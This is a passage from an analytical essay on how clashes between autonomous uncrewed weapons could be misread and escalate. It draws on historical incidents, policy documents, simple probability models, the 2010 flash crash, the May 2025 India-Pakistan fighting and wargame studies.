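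Waiting also helps show whether a shot was intended. Suppose a boat with a 1 percent chance of firing unintentionally fires once, and nothing else happens for an hour. If that quiet hour would follow 20 percent of intended attacks and 95 percent of unintended shots, the estimated probability that the shot was intended falls from 83 percent to 50 percent. The hour is much less informative if China might have wanted to fire just once, as a warning. And if a larger attack is coming, the destroyer may not survive the wait.

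All these inputs are invented, and officials in a crisis don't work through Bayes' rule. They probably lean towards seeing intent. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis argued that governments tend to see a rival's behaviour as more planned and coordinated than it is.

### Why "it was an accident" is hard to believe

China would probably say that the boat fired by accident whether or not it had. Suppose a government would say so 95 percent of the time after a real accident and 80 percent of the time after a deliberate attack. Hearing the claim should then lower the Americans' estimate of the chance that the attack was deliberate by only three points, from 83 percent to 80.

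An action that would weaken an attacker is more persuasive. If China brought all its boats of that type back to port, it would be giving up weapons it would need in a war. If an innocent government would do this 60 percent of the time and a guilty one 10 percent, the probability the Americans assign to intent would fall from 83 percent to 44 percent. But an innocent government that fears American retaliation has good reason to keep its boats at sea.

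China could try to prove its innocence by releasing the boat's software and records. But these might show which ships the software recognises, how close it lets them come and which decoys fool it, and the US Navy could use that information to defeat every other boat of the same type. The Americans would also have to consider that China might have edited the records before releasing them. Any scheme for using logs as proof has to solve this problem.

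The government that owns the machine may not know what happened either. If it quickly denies everything in good faith, it may have to retract the denial later, and people will then doubt its next statement too. In January 2020 Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran denied this for three days before admitting that it had shot the plane down by mistake.

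A case involving a crewed aircraft suggests how much the existing relationship between two states affects how one interprets an attack by the other. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 American sailors. Iraq apologised and said its pilot had mistaken the ship for an Iranian one. The Reagan administration accepted this, even though Iraq never let American investigators interview the pilot. The United States was leaning towards Iraq in the Iran-Iraq War, and Iraq had no obvious reason to attack an American ship.

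In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The United States apologised and sent a delegation to Beijing the next month to explain that the CIA had picked the wrong building. The Chinese government rejected this detailed explanation, and many people in China couldn't believe that such an advanced military had made so basic a mistake. A military's reputation for reliability can make a true account of an accident harder to believe.

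### Signals of restraint

A government can also judge intent by how the other side behaves before and after a shot. In February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships, the *Yorktown* and the *Caron*, in Black Sea waters claimed by the Soviet Union, after warning by radio that they might. Nobody fired, because the American crews could see that the Soviets were making a point with the mildest force available. Software that treated any deliberate collision as an attack might have fired.

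Captains also show restraint in less obvious ways. They may turn away, switch off a fire-control radar or leave their guns pointing fore and aft. Target-recognition software that sorts vessels into types can miss all of these signals unless its developers trained it to detect them. They could do so, but a rival that learned which signals stop a boat from firing could fake them in wartime. Militaries therefore have reason to keep the list of signals secret, which makes the signals much less useful in peacetime.

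It is also hard to tell why an uncrewed boat held fire. When a crew tracks a target and doesn't shoot, the other side can usually assume somebody decided not to. An autonomous boat may hold fire because of its orders, or because its camera never picked up the other ship. Players in a RAND wargame, discussed later, had trouble with such signals.

One advantage of machines is that a navy can program an uncrewed boat to hold fire even if it is hit, which is hard to ask of sailors.

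### What the three powers say about human control

If the Americans knew when Chinese boats may fire without approval, they could at least judge whether a standing rule was a likely explanation for a shot. The three powers' published policies are little help with this.

The Department of Defense directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which can vary with the weapon and the situation, according to an American white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service. A commander can exercise that judgment when deciding where, when and why to send the weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the requirement doesn't mean a person approves each shot.

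The directive does not require senior officials to review a supervised autonomous weapon that selects and attacks equipment to defend deployed uncrewed craft, though ordinary approval procedures still apply. This exemption matters for encounters at sea because the Pentagon could put a gun on an uncrewed boat and let it fire on approaching drones, supervised by a person who can stop it, without the special review required for most autonomous weapons.

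A rival that knows the directive well can't rely on it for long. CSIS notes that the June 2026 order put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The White House memorandum also calls for a classified annex on sensitive national security matters that rivals won't be able to read. In his letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked what would limit the risks if a revision made commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement over the use of force.

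China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) sorts these weapons into unacceptable ones, which states would ban, and acceptable ones, which each country would regulate in its own way. It describes an unacceptable weapon as one that, at a minimum, is lethal, operates without human control for its whole task, can't be stopped once it starts, kills regardless of the target or circumstances, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any military would want such a weapon, so this ban would restrict China very little. A much broader proposal from seven European countries that year would have outlawed any lethal weapon operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that reports on disarmament talks.

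Some weapons fit neither of China's two classes, "acceptable" and "unacceptable". For example, a boat that attacks warships but not merchant ships while out of radio contact doesn't kill indiscriminately, so it isn't in the unacceptable class, but people can't suspend it at any time, as the acceptable class requires. In a later paper, China (2025) supported continued talks in Geneva without mentioning the two classes, so it isn't clear how much they still guide Chinese policy.

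Russia told the Geneva group in 2021 that existing law was sufficient and that the law of armed conflict did not need to be adapted to autonomous weapons. Russia (2024) repeated the point. In its 2025 submission, Russia said its armed forces had adopted a concept for developing and using AI weapons in 2022. *No New Rules Needed*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, explains that Russia holds commanders responsible for the missions they order but treats the "forms and methods" of human control as its own to decide.

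An outsider can therefore use Russia's position to work out whom to blame after a shot, but not to predict when one will come. The law of armed conflict mostly applies once fighting has begun, so it gives little guidance on how close two boats may come in peacetime.

The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* finds that governments have adopted similar-sounding principles for military AI, such as responsibility and reliability, but are likely to apply them quite differently. The three powers all say that people must remain responsible, which a reader could easily mistake for agreement about who or what fires the weapon.

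### A clash with no malfunction

Suppose an uncrewed American boat patrols a disputed strait with a supervised gun that may fire on any uncrewed craft approaching fast within 300 metres. A Chinese frigate sends a small drone boat to photograph it. The drone approaches at 40 knots, fast enough to cover the last 300 metres in about 15 seconds. The American supervisor could intervene but sees no reason to, and the gun sinks the drone.

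The Americans see one piece of equipment protecting another, with nobody hurt. The Chinese frigate's captain knows that China says acceptable weapons are always under human control, and assumes the American gun works that way. The captain concludes that an American officer chose to sink a Chinese naval craft, and sinks the American boat in return, so each side has lost one machine.

The captain thinks the two sides are now even. But to the Americans, a crewed warship has fired on a US Navy vessel on an officer's orders, which is much more serious than an automatic gun stopping a drone. They send a destroyer to guard the next boat.

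Political scientists call this inadvertent escalation, which happens when a deliberate act crosses a line the actor didn't know the rival had drawn. Accidental escalation starts with something nobody ordered, such as a malfunction. Better testing would not prevent the clash in the strait, since both machines worked as their owners intended.

Real captains deciding whether to fire rely on their orders, on intelligence and on what the other side did last time, and are unlikely to consult a Geneva working paper. The rules for opening fire are secret in all three countries. Published doctrine probably matters more afterwards, when officials in the capitals try to work out what the other side meant.

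### People misread each other too

In July 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they mistook for an attacking F-14 fighter. They were fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz at the time, and the airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and broadcasting a civilian code. But an operator had also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at the airport. The airliner didn't answer the ship's radio warnings, many of which went out on a military frequency that it wasn't monitoring. Navy investigators concluded that the crew, under stress, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

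This is strong evidence that removing autonomous weapons wouldn't end misreading. The computer had the airliner's correct altitude, but whether a machine would have spared the plane depends on its rules. Software programmed to fire on any aircraft that flew towards the ship and ignored its warnings might also have shot it down.

The crew of the nearby American frigate USS *Sides* was watching the same aircraft, and its captain had judged that it wasn't a threat. People with similar information often disagree, and someone who is right may stop the others in time, although nobody did that day. Two ships would probably get the same answer from the same software, even if that answer was wrong.

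Iran then had to judge whether the *Vincennes* had fired on purpose. The United States expressed regret and published much of its investigation within seven weeks. It could question the crew and study the ship's recordings, which many owners of a sunken drone boat could not do. Iran still called the shoot-down deliberate, and saw further proof in the medal the Navy later gave the ship's captain for his time in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

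Iran believed the attack was deliberate, but this didn't lead to a wider war with the United States. About two weeks after the shoot-down, Iran accepted a UN ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Some historians think the loss of the airliner helped persuade Iran's leaders to accept, because they took it as a sign that the Americans were about to join the war on Iraq's side.

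## How a local clash can grow into a wider war

Most incidents stay local, even when one side misreads them. A clash grows only if replies are, on average, stronger than the acts that provoked them.

The speed of replies does not affect whether an exchange of fire grows, but it determines how long people have to stop it. If each side sends back 1.2 times the force it received, 20 replies multiply the force by 1.2²⁰, or about 38. With three seconds between replies, this takes one minute. With ten minutes, it takes more than three hours, long enough for an aide to wake a minister and the minister to telephone the other capital. If each side instead sends back 0.8 times the force it received, the twentieth reply has about 1 percent of the force of the first shot, and the clash dies out.

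The two sides can have different ratios, and the exchange grows if the product of the two is above 1. If one side replies at 1.5 and the other at 0.6, each pair of replies multiplies the force by 0.9, so one restrained side can end the clash. But mild restraint may not be enough. Altmann and Sauer recount how the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million in April 2011 because two sellers' pricing programs were reacting to each other. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out that one program set its price at 0.998 times the other's, slightly undercutting it, while the other charged 1.27 times the first one's price. The product was about 1.27, so the price rose by roughly 27 percent each time both updated. Nobody bought the book, and eventually one seller intervened.

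A military that intends to reply exactly in kind can still use more force than it received if it overestimates the damage it has suffered. If both sides overestimate by 10 percent each time, the force grows almost sevenfold over 20 replies.

Altmann and Sauer worry most about swarms that face each other at close range during a political crisis. The software would have to react to signs of an attack within a split second, by dodging or shooting back, and it might mistake the glint of the sun for a rocket's flame. Rivals can't test their swarms against each other beforehand, so neither would know how strongly its own swarm would respond to the other's actions, let alone how the two sets of responses would combine. Altmann and Sauer add that this kind of runaway exchange requires both sides to have autonomous weapons.

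### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets have the best-documented example of fast programs driving one another to a result nobody wanted. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, when prices were already unsteady, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official report's finding that the program was set to sell an amount equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

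High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of these contracts and quickly sold them on, often to one another. This raised trading volume, and because the selling program was selling a fixed share of that volume, it sold faster as the market fell. In 13 minutes it sold about 35,000 contracts. By 2:45:28, standing offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

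At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 they had almost recovered. The program that set off the fall kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, so a short pause was enough to halt the fall while the program was still running. By then the disruption had spread to other markets. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level.

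The crash didn't require a malfunction, because trading habits that worked on an ordinary day couldn't absorb an unusually large sale. Kirilenko and colleagues compared the high-frequency traders' behaviour during the crash with that of the three previous days, second by second, and found that they responded to price changes as they had before. Across those four days, they and the slower middlemen never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, less than a tenth of what the program was trying to sell.

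Explaining the stock market crash of 6 May 2010 took much longer than the crash itself. Two American regulators released their findings on 30 September, almost five months later, even though they had records of the trades and did not need to search for wreckage (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010).

### Where weapons differ from shares

The crash is strong evidence that programs working as designed can together produce a disaster, but it is a poor guide to how far a fight would spread. A trading program can keep buying and selling all day, whereas a boat runs out of missiles. An exchange that began with one missile and grew by a factor of 1.2 each round would use about 187 missiles in 20 rounds. If each fleet carried 40, one fleet would run out in the sixteenth round. The exchange would probably end sooner, because some boats would be sunk with missiles still aboard.

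Weapons also take time to arrive. A cruise missile flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour takes almost two minutes to travel 30 kilometres, and a drone boat at 40 knots takes about 24 minutes. Replies three seconds apart are possible only with guns at close range, or with jamming and cyber attacks. A one-minute battle would therefore mainly involve craft that were already close together.

In other ways, a clash between autonomous weapons would be harder to stop or undo than a market crash. Altmann and Sauer point out that a market authority can suspend trading, but states have no authority above them to halt a clash. American exchanges also cancelled the most extreme trades of the 6 May 2010 flash crash, whereas the sinking of a ship cannot be reversed. A navy could program its boats to stop after a few shots until a person approved more, but if the rival's boats had no such limit, the first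 navy might lose its boats while waiting for approval.

Even a very fast exchange would probably destroy just a few dozen machines at first. It would become a war only if commanders sent in other forces, and they would have minutes or hours to decide.

### Why commanders might strike first

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may fear that the burglar is about to shoot, the burglar may realise this and decide to shoot first, and the householder may realise that too. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. It can lead to a fight that neither wanted, even if both are right about the other's gun.

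Suppose a side would lose 100 if its rival struck first and 90 if it struck first itself, because it would still be in a war, though on slightly better terms. If *p* is the chance that the rival is about to attack, the expected loss from waiting is 100*p*, so striking makes sense only if *p* is above 90 percent. If a new weapon reduces the loss from striking first to 40, the threshold falls to 40 percent. A side that initially put the risk at 30 percent would still wait. But it knows that the rival's threshold has fallen too and that the rival is watching it just as nervously, so its estimate may soon pass 40 percent.

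Crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, depends heavily on how many enemy weapons a single weapon can destroy. Cold War planners learned this from missiles with several warheads. One warhead could destroy a missile carrying ten, which made such missiles both powerful and tempting to attack. Altmann and Sauer note that this concern influenced later arms treaties.

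The same arithmetic applies to drones. In this example, each side has 100 drones that destroy themselves on impact. Each drone has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target, and the attacker knows where every target is.

| How the rival keeps its 100 drones | Drones we send | Rival drones we destroy | Drones we have left | Drones the rival has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at each of 100 sites | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
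| 20 on each of five ships | 20 | about 94 | 80 | about 6 |

Attacking a rival's scattered drones would be foolish, since the attacker would use up its whole force to destroy half of the rival's, but attacking the ships carrying them would almost win the war at once. Small drones have short ranges, so something usually has to carry them most of the way. In a 2016 American test, fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones that flew as a swarm. Destroying those jets on the runway would have eliminated the whole swarm.

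Altmann and Sauer think autonomous swarms would also make planned attacks more tempting. Swarms put no soldiers at risk, could be cheap, and could overwhelm defences by arriving from many directions at once. Small drones could also kill political or military leaders. Altmann and Sauer base their case on the combination of these advantages. They accept that none is very new by itself, and that a weapon's low price doesn't necessarily make anyone more likely to use it.

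Scattering cheap drones calms a crisis only if both sides have also made their most valuable forces hard to destroy in one attack. An army could hide thousands of drones in sheds, trucks and shipping containers, and a commander who expects most of them to survive an attack can wait for better information. However, the same drones might be able to hit the rival's airfields and aircraft carriers, which are few and expensive, and the rival would have more reason to worry because it couldn't find the drones. The US Navy would find it difficult to make its forces harder to destroy in one attack because it concentrates much of its air power on a few large ships.

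Scattered forces are also harder to command. A general who expects an attack to cut the radio links to 500 drone teams may authorise them in advance to fire under certain conditions. This would help the force survive a first strike, but would also make it more likely to start shooting because of a false alarm.

### What speed does to commanders

According to *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, GovAI's summary of his talk, Michael Horowitz focuses on two features of autonomous weapons: the greater speed of operations and the loss of human control over choices in battle. In a 2019 article with the same main title, he also considered how the opacity of the weapons' programming adds to uncertainty about what they can do.

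NTI's *Risky Business* reports the view that ordinary, non-nuclear uses of autonomy could pose a "large risk" to crisis stability. A country that fights at machine speed may win or lose faster. A government that expects a war to last months can absorb a bad first day and negotiate, but it has a much stronger reason to attack first if it fears losing its fleet within a day.

Faster detection can also give leaders more time to decide. If a missile will land in ten minutes and analysts need four to recognise it, leaders have six minutes left. Software that recognised it in one minute would give them nine. Horowitz thinks this could ease the pressure for a hasty strike. But the benefit comes from decision-support systems that help people interpret warnings, and a government could use these without letting any weapon choose its own targets.

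A commentary published by RAND (2020) argues that autonomous weapons are likely to create significant risks of escalation between the United States and Russia. It also says that history gives reason to doubt predictions that a new technology will revolutionise war. There is no recorded fight between two swarms that could settle the question, and the simulated crises in the next section test only parts of it.

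### How a conventional fight could threaten nuclear forces

Nuclear-armed states deter attack partly through a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of their weapons would survive a surprise attack to retaliate. Submarines survive by hiding in the ocean, and truck-mounted missile launchers by moving around. If autonomous craft could find and follow these submarines and launchers, their owner might fear losing them early in a crisis and be tempted to use them first.

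Horowitz describes how drones could circle over the areas where an adversary's launchers move, while software combined their pictures with other intelligence almost immediately. Seabed sensors could detect submarines passing through narrow waters, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Striking the launchers would be difficult, he explains, because an attacker would have to track them across a large country all at once and get the information to its weapons, and the launchers might move before the weapons arrived.

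The ocean is even harder to monitor. If we assume an underwater drone could detect a quiet submarine five kilometres away, it would cover about 79 square kilometres. The South China Sea covers roughly 3.5 million square kilometres, so watching all of it would take about 45,000 drones, not counting those away recharging. The drones could also send data only slowly, in small amounts and over short distances.

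A disarming attack has to destroy nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. An attacker with a 90 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines would have only a 35 percent chance of destroying all ten. For a 95 percent chance of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.5 percent chance against each. A single surviving submarine might carry enough warheads to destroy many cities, so a rational leader should be very reluctant to attack.

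Calculations like these may not reassure leaders. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent AI's attempts to find hidden nuclear forces. But they warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. A government that doubts its submarines are safe might plan to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before any warhead lands, or authorize field commanders to fire if they lose contact with the capital.

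Both steps would make a false alarm more dangerous. Between 1977 and 1984, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, almost three a week, according to figures cited by Kempkey and colleagues. People had to assess each one before ruling out an attack. Raising the alert level can also weaken safeguards. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Air Force rushed new Minuteman missiles into readiness at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. One crew could have launched them without authorisation, because the missiles had no coded locks and only one launch control centre was working.

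Horowitz predicts that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways to speed up its nuclear forces. The danger would then be greatest in states with small or exposed arsenals. He notes that uncrewed craft might help these states, since a nuclear-armed drone that could stay at sea for months would be harder to destroy than a submarine that often returns to port. But there would be no crew aboard to prevent an accident, and he expects most governments to value control too highly to build such a drone. He acknowledges that Russia, with its Poseidon torpedo, is the exception.

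An attacker could also threaten nuclear forces without meaning to. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), the political scientist Barry Posen argued that a conventional naval war between NATO and the Soviet Union could gradually destroy Soviet missile submarines, because NATO's navies would be hunting all kinds of submarine in the same waters. Autonomous weapons could create the same risk. If the US Navy sent underwater drones to sink Chinese attack submarines, one of them might mistake a submarine carrying nuclear missiles for a target. Operators on shore might be unable to recall the drone before it attacked, and Beijing would see only that it had lost part of its nuclear deterrent.

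Command networks create a similar risk because the major powers use some of the same early-warning and communications links for conventional and nuclear forces. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment calls this "entanglement". Klare explains that an attack meant to disrupt conventional forces could therefore look like preparation for a nuclear strike. For example, a drone programmed to attack any large military radar could hit one that also warns of nuclear missiles.

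Ukraine has already attacked parts of Russia's nuclear forces with drones. In May 2024 its drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia. In June 2025 its agents launched 117 drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases and destroyed or damaged a number of bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond to either attack with nuclear weapons, which is evidence against the idea that any drone strike on nuclear forces will lead to nuclear war. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to think a nuclear strike would follow, and the same attacks by the United States would have been far more alarming.

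### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 are the closest thing yet to a test. This was the first time two nuclear-armed states had used drones against each other on a large scale.

On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it described as militant bases. Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian fighters, and India later admitted losing some aircraft.

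Over the next two days both sides relied heavily on drones. India attacked Pakistani air defences, and Pakistan said on 8 May that it had brought down 25 Israeli-made Harop drones. India said that Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 locations that night. Early on 10 May India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases, and Pakistan attacked Indian bases with missiles and drones. A ceasefire began at 5 p.m. Indian time that day.

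A Harop can circle over an area until its operator uses its camera to choose a target. India also owns the older Harpy, which fits the definition of an autonomous strike system because it finds and attacks radars by itself. Public accounts don't establish how India set up each weapon, and most of the Pakistani drones seem to have been simple craft that people steered or sent to chosen points. The fighting is therefore better evidence about large numbers of drones than about autonomy.

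The drones may have helped to contain the crisis. After losses in the air battle of 7 May, they let each government hit back without sending pilots across the border. When a drone was lost over Lahore, neither country had a pilot's death or capture to respond to. But the fighting grew for three more days. The drones also tested and damaged air defences, which may have made the missile strikes of 10 May easier. One case is not enough to tell whether the drones delayed those strikes or helped lead to them.

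Each major reply took hours or days, so both governments had time to think and foreign governments had time to call. On 10 May Pakistan's director-general of military operations telephoned his Indian counterpart on a line the two armies had kept open for decades, and they agreed to stop fighting. Senior American officials had been calling both capitals, and President Trump announced the ceasefire before either side did. Pakistan thanked him for his help, while India insisted that the two countries had settled it directly. Each account suited the government that gave it, since Pakistan wants outsiders involved in Kashmir and India doesn't. The American calls probably helped, but the two armies still needed a working line to reach the agreement.

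Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that autonomous weapons could attack nuclear-related sites and provoke nuclear retaliation, and adds that India "launched such an attack" in 2025. He doesn't identify the target, but it could be the Nur Khan air base near Rawalpindi, which Indian missiles hit on 10 May and which is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. There is no public evidence that an autonomous weapon chose that target or that India meant to threaten the arsenal. On the day of the strike, Pakistani officials let it be known, possibly to alarm other countries, that the body in charge of nuclear weapons would meet. The defence minister then denied that any meeting had taken place.

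Kempkey and colleagues point out that great powers now back opposite sides in the rivalry between India and Pakistan for the first time, with the United States closer to India and China closer to Pakistan. Neither power joined the fighting in 2025, and one pressed for peace. In a clash between the United States and China, no outside country would have comparable influence over both.

Allies can also widen a clash. Kempkey and colleagues describe this danger at Second Thomas Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea where Chinese ships have obstructed Philippine ones. The United States has a defence treaty with the Philippines that covers armed attacks on "public vessels" and doesn't say that anyone must be aboard. The Philippine navy already has uncrewed boats from the United States. If China sank one, the Philippines could ask for American help, and the United States would have to decide whether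 an empty boat was worth a confrontation. Refusing might make other allies doubt American promises, but agreeing would turn a dispute over one boat into a crisis between nuclear powers.

### Multiplying the chain

Kempkey and colleagues describe how a smaller war could become a war between great powers by multiplying four terms. These are how often such wars occur, how often great powers join on opposing sides, how often that leads to escalation, and how often efforts to de-escalate fail. An adapted version works for incidents between uncrewed craft:

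wider clashes a year = incidents a year × chance of misreading × chance of an armed reply × chance that de-escalation fails

Each probability after the first applies only to incidents that reached the previous stage. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 20 incidents a year, one side misreads 10 percent of them, 20 percent of the misread ones lead to an armed reply, and de-escalation fails after 5 percent of those replies. That gives two misread incidents, 0.4 armed replies and 0.02 wider clashes a year, or one wider clash every 50 years on average.

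| Change from the example | Wider clashes a year | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.02 | 50 years |
| Incidents rise from 20 to 40 | 0.04 | 25 years |
| Misreading rises from 10% to 15% | 0.03 | about 33 years |
| Armed replies rise from 20% to 25% | 0.025 | 40 years |
| Failed de-escalation rises from 5% to 10% | 0.04 | 25 years |

Doubling any term doubles the result, but an increase of five percentage points matters most for the smallest probability, which here is the chance that de-escalation fails. If leaders who used to stop 95 percent of armed exchanges now stop only 90 percent, the danger doubles, just as it would if the number of incidents doubled. That change could be very hard to notice, because at 0.4 armed replies a year an observer would see about four in a decade, and leaders would probably stop all four at either rate.

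The Cold War record has a similar problem. The superpowers backed opposing sides in dozens of proxy wars, none of which led to a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the risk was high but was managed successfully because the two sides had communication channels, hours in which to decide and a shared understanding of nuclear limits. The record also fits a simpler explanation, that the risk was low. If there were 40 such wars, the absence of any superpower war would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 7 percent for each. Even a precise figure would not apply to drone incidents, because they differ from proxy wars.

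The product also omits some routes to war, such as when a government correctly concludes that an attack was deliberate and retaliates. It leaves out the size of incidents too, although one large incident may be more dangerous than ten small ones.

A more serious weakness is that the terms tend to rise together. In a crisis, encounters and suspicion increase, commanders may receive looser orders on when to fire, and leaders may find it harder to back down. If all four terms doubled, the result would rise sixteenfold, from 0.02 to 0.32 a year.

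If a decade has nine calm years like the original example and one crisis year in which every term doubles, the true average is 0.05 wider clashes a year. Multiplying the ten-year averages of the four terms gives only about 0.03. The crisis year accounts for almost two-thirds of the decade's risk, so a telephone line that works only in calm years would not reduce most of that risk.

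## What wargames and experiments have found

Much of the evidence about how a clash between autonomous weapons might develop comes from wargames and survey experiments. In a wargame, players act as commanders or officials in an invented conflict and decide what to do as it unfolds. In a survey experiment, researchers give people slightly different versions of the same hypothetical scenario and compare their answers.

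### What a game can show

A wargame can show that a course of events is possible and why sensible people might follow it. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), RAND wargame designer Yuna Wong cites Schelling's remark that even very intelligent people can't list the things that have not occurred to them. A game forces players to consider some of those things. According to an article in War on the Rocks, when a game runs only once or twice, how the players reach a decision is as valuable as the decision itself.

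Wargames can't show how often something will happen. Their designers usually start from a crisis that is already going badly, so the results can't be used to estimate how common such crises are. A single game that ends in escalation is also weak evidence of how likely escalation is, because even if only one crisis in 20 escalated, a game would have a 5 percent chance of showing it. Players may also be bolder than real officials, because nobody dies if they make a mistake.

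A wargame designed for one question is often useless for another. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, modified a commercial tabletop game to see how remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles would perform in small land battles. The results could help an army choose vehicles, but not judge whether the vehicles would start a war. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns analysts against reusing combat games to study deterrence or the control of escalation, because political questions require very different information from military ones.

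### RAND's game at machine speed

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong and eight colleagues, describes the wargame closest to the feared scenario. The game was set in a future where China was the dominant power in its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether a conflict would escalate at machine speed if machines made decisions at that speed.

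Players used their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. Letting weapons fire without approval resembles throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken, because the other driver can see that you can no longer swerve. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. But a rival can't see a software setting, so it has to take the player's word for it. If the rival doesn't believe the threat, the player has given up control during a crisis and gained nothing.

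The speed of the autonomous systems caused inadvertent escalation in the game. Wong says the machines escalated in ways the human players didn't expect and couldn't manage. The fighting grew until people died, and the first deaths "really raised the temperature". Before the game, her team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring.

RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends more games with other scenarios. Its findings came from a single game, with no slower version for comparison, so the effect of the weapons' speed can't be separated from that of the rest of the scenario. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals between rivals, especially signals of de-escalation. It lists this as an implication for deterrence, but it is better read as an informed prediction than as a measurement from the game.

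A later game, by the Center for a New American Security and Stanford's Hoover Institution, simulated a crisis in the South China Sea involving large uncrewed American and Chinese fleets. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that the expert players favoured safety rules for uncrewed craft even if only the United States and its allies followed them. This was their considered judgement after working through the problem, but nobody measured how much the rules would reduce the risk.

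### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Destroying a machine seems to provoke a much milder response than killing a crew. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this on 28 people with military experience, randomly assigned to seven teams that each acted as a US military planning cell. In the scenario, forces of the fictional state of Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft with a missile as it flew over a US ally. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

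Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator, a remotely piloted drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12, a small crewed plane, and that its crew of four had died. Everything else in the story was the same.

| | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crewed plane (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Would send forces to recover wreckage or remains | 1, if it was easy | 2 |
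| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Worried that retaliation would escalate the crisis | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

Teams that lost a drone proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and shows of force, and one threatened strikes if Katunia downed another. But they joked about the drone having no pilot, and one officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." In contrast, a colonel on a team that had lost a crew announced that the gloves were off.

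If the type of aircraft had made no difference, all three recommendations to strike would have fallen in the crewed group by chance only once in 35 tries. The difference is therefore probably real, but seven games are too few to show how big it is. By the same arithmetic as for weapons trials, finding no recommendations to strike among four teams is consistent with a true rate of up to 53 percent.

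Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they picked milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived, so deaths explain only part of the difference. The price of the aircraft may explain a little, since a crewed MC-12 costs about $17 million and a Predator drone just over $4 million, but the teams that lost a crew never mentioned price.

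Russia's behaviour in 2015 fits the pattern. It publicly ignored Turkey's shoot-down of a Russian drone in October, but bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month. This is useful support from outside the United States, because all the players in the wargames had American military backgrounds. Elected leaders, who worry more about public opinion, might respond differently from both the players and Russia.

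### Fewer reprisals, more provocations

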